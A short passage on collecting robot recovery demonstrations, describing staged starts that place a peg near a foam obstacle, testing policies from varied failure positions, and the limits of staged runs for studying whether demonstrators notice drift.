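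In a staged start, software places the peg 6 mm from the obstacle and stops, and the demonstrator steers it out, so the demonstrator doesn't have to perform the dangerous approach. A robot that drifts there by itself is usually still moving toward the obstacle when it arrives, so some starts should include a small, slow push in that direction. *EgoRecovery* tests policies from varied failed positions that differ from those in its training data, which helps detect a policy that has only memorized a few escapes.

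In a staged start, the demonstrator knows from the outset that the peg is in the wrong place, so the run can't show whether they would have noticed the drift. Testing the prediction that constant feedback makes people worse at noticing their errors therefore requires ordinary runs in which they make their own mistakes, preferably next to the foam obstacle.
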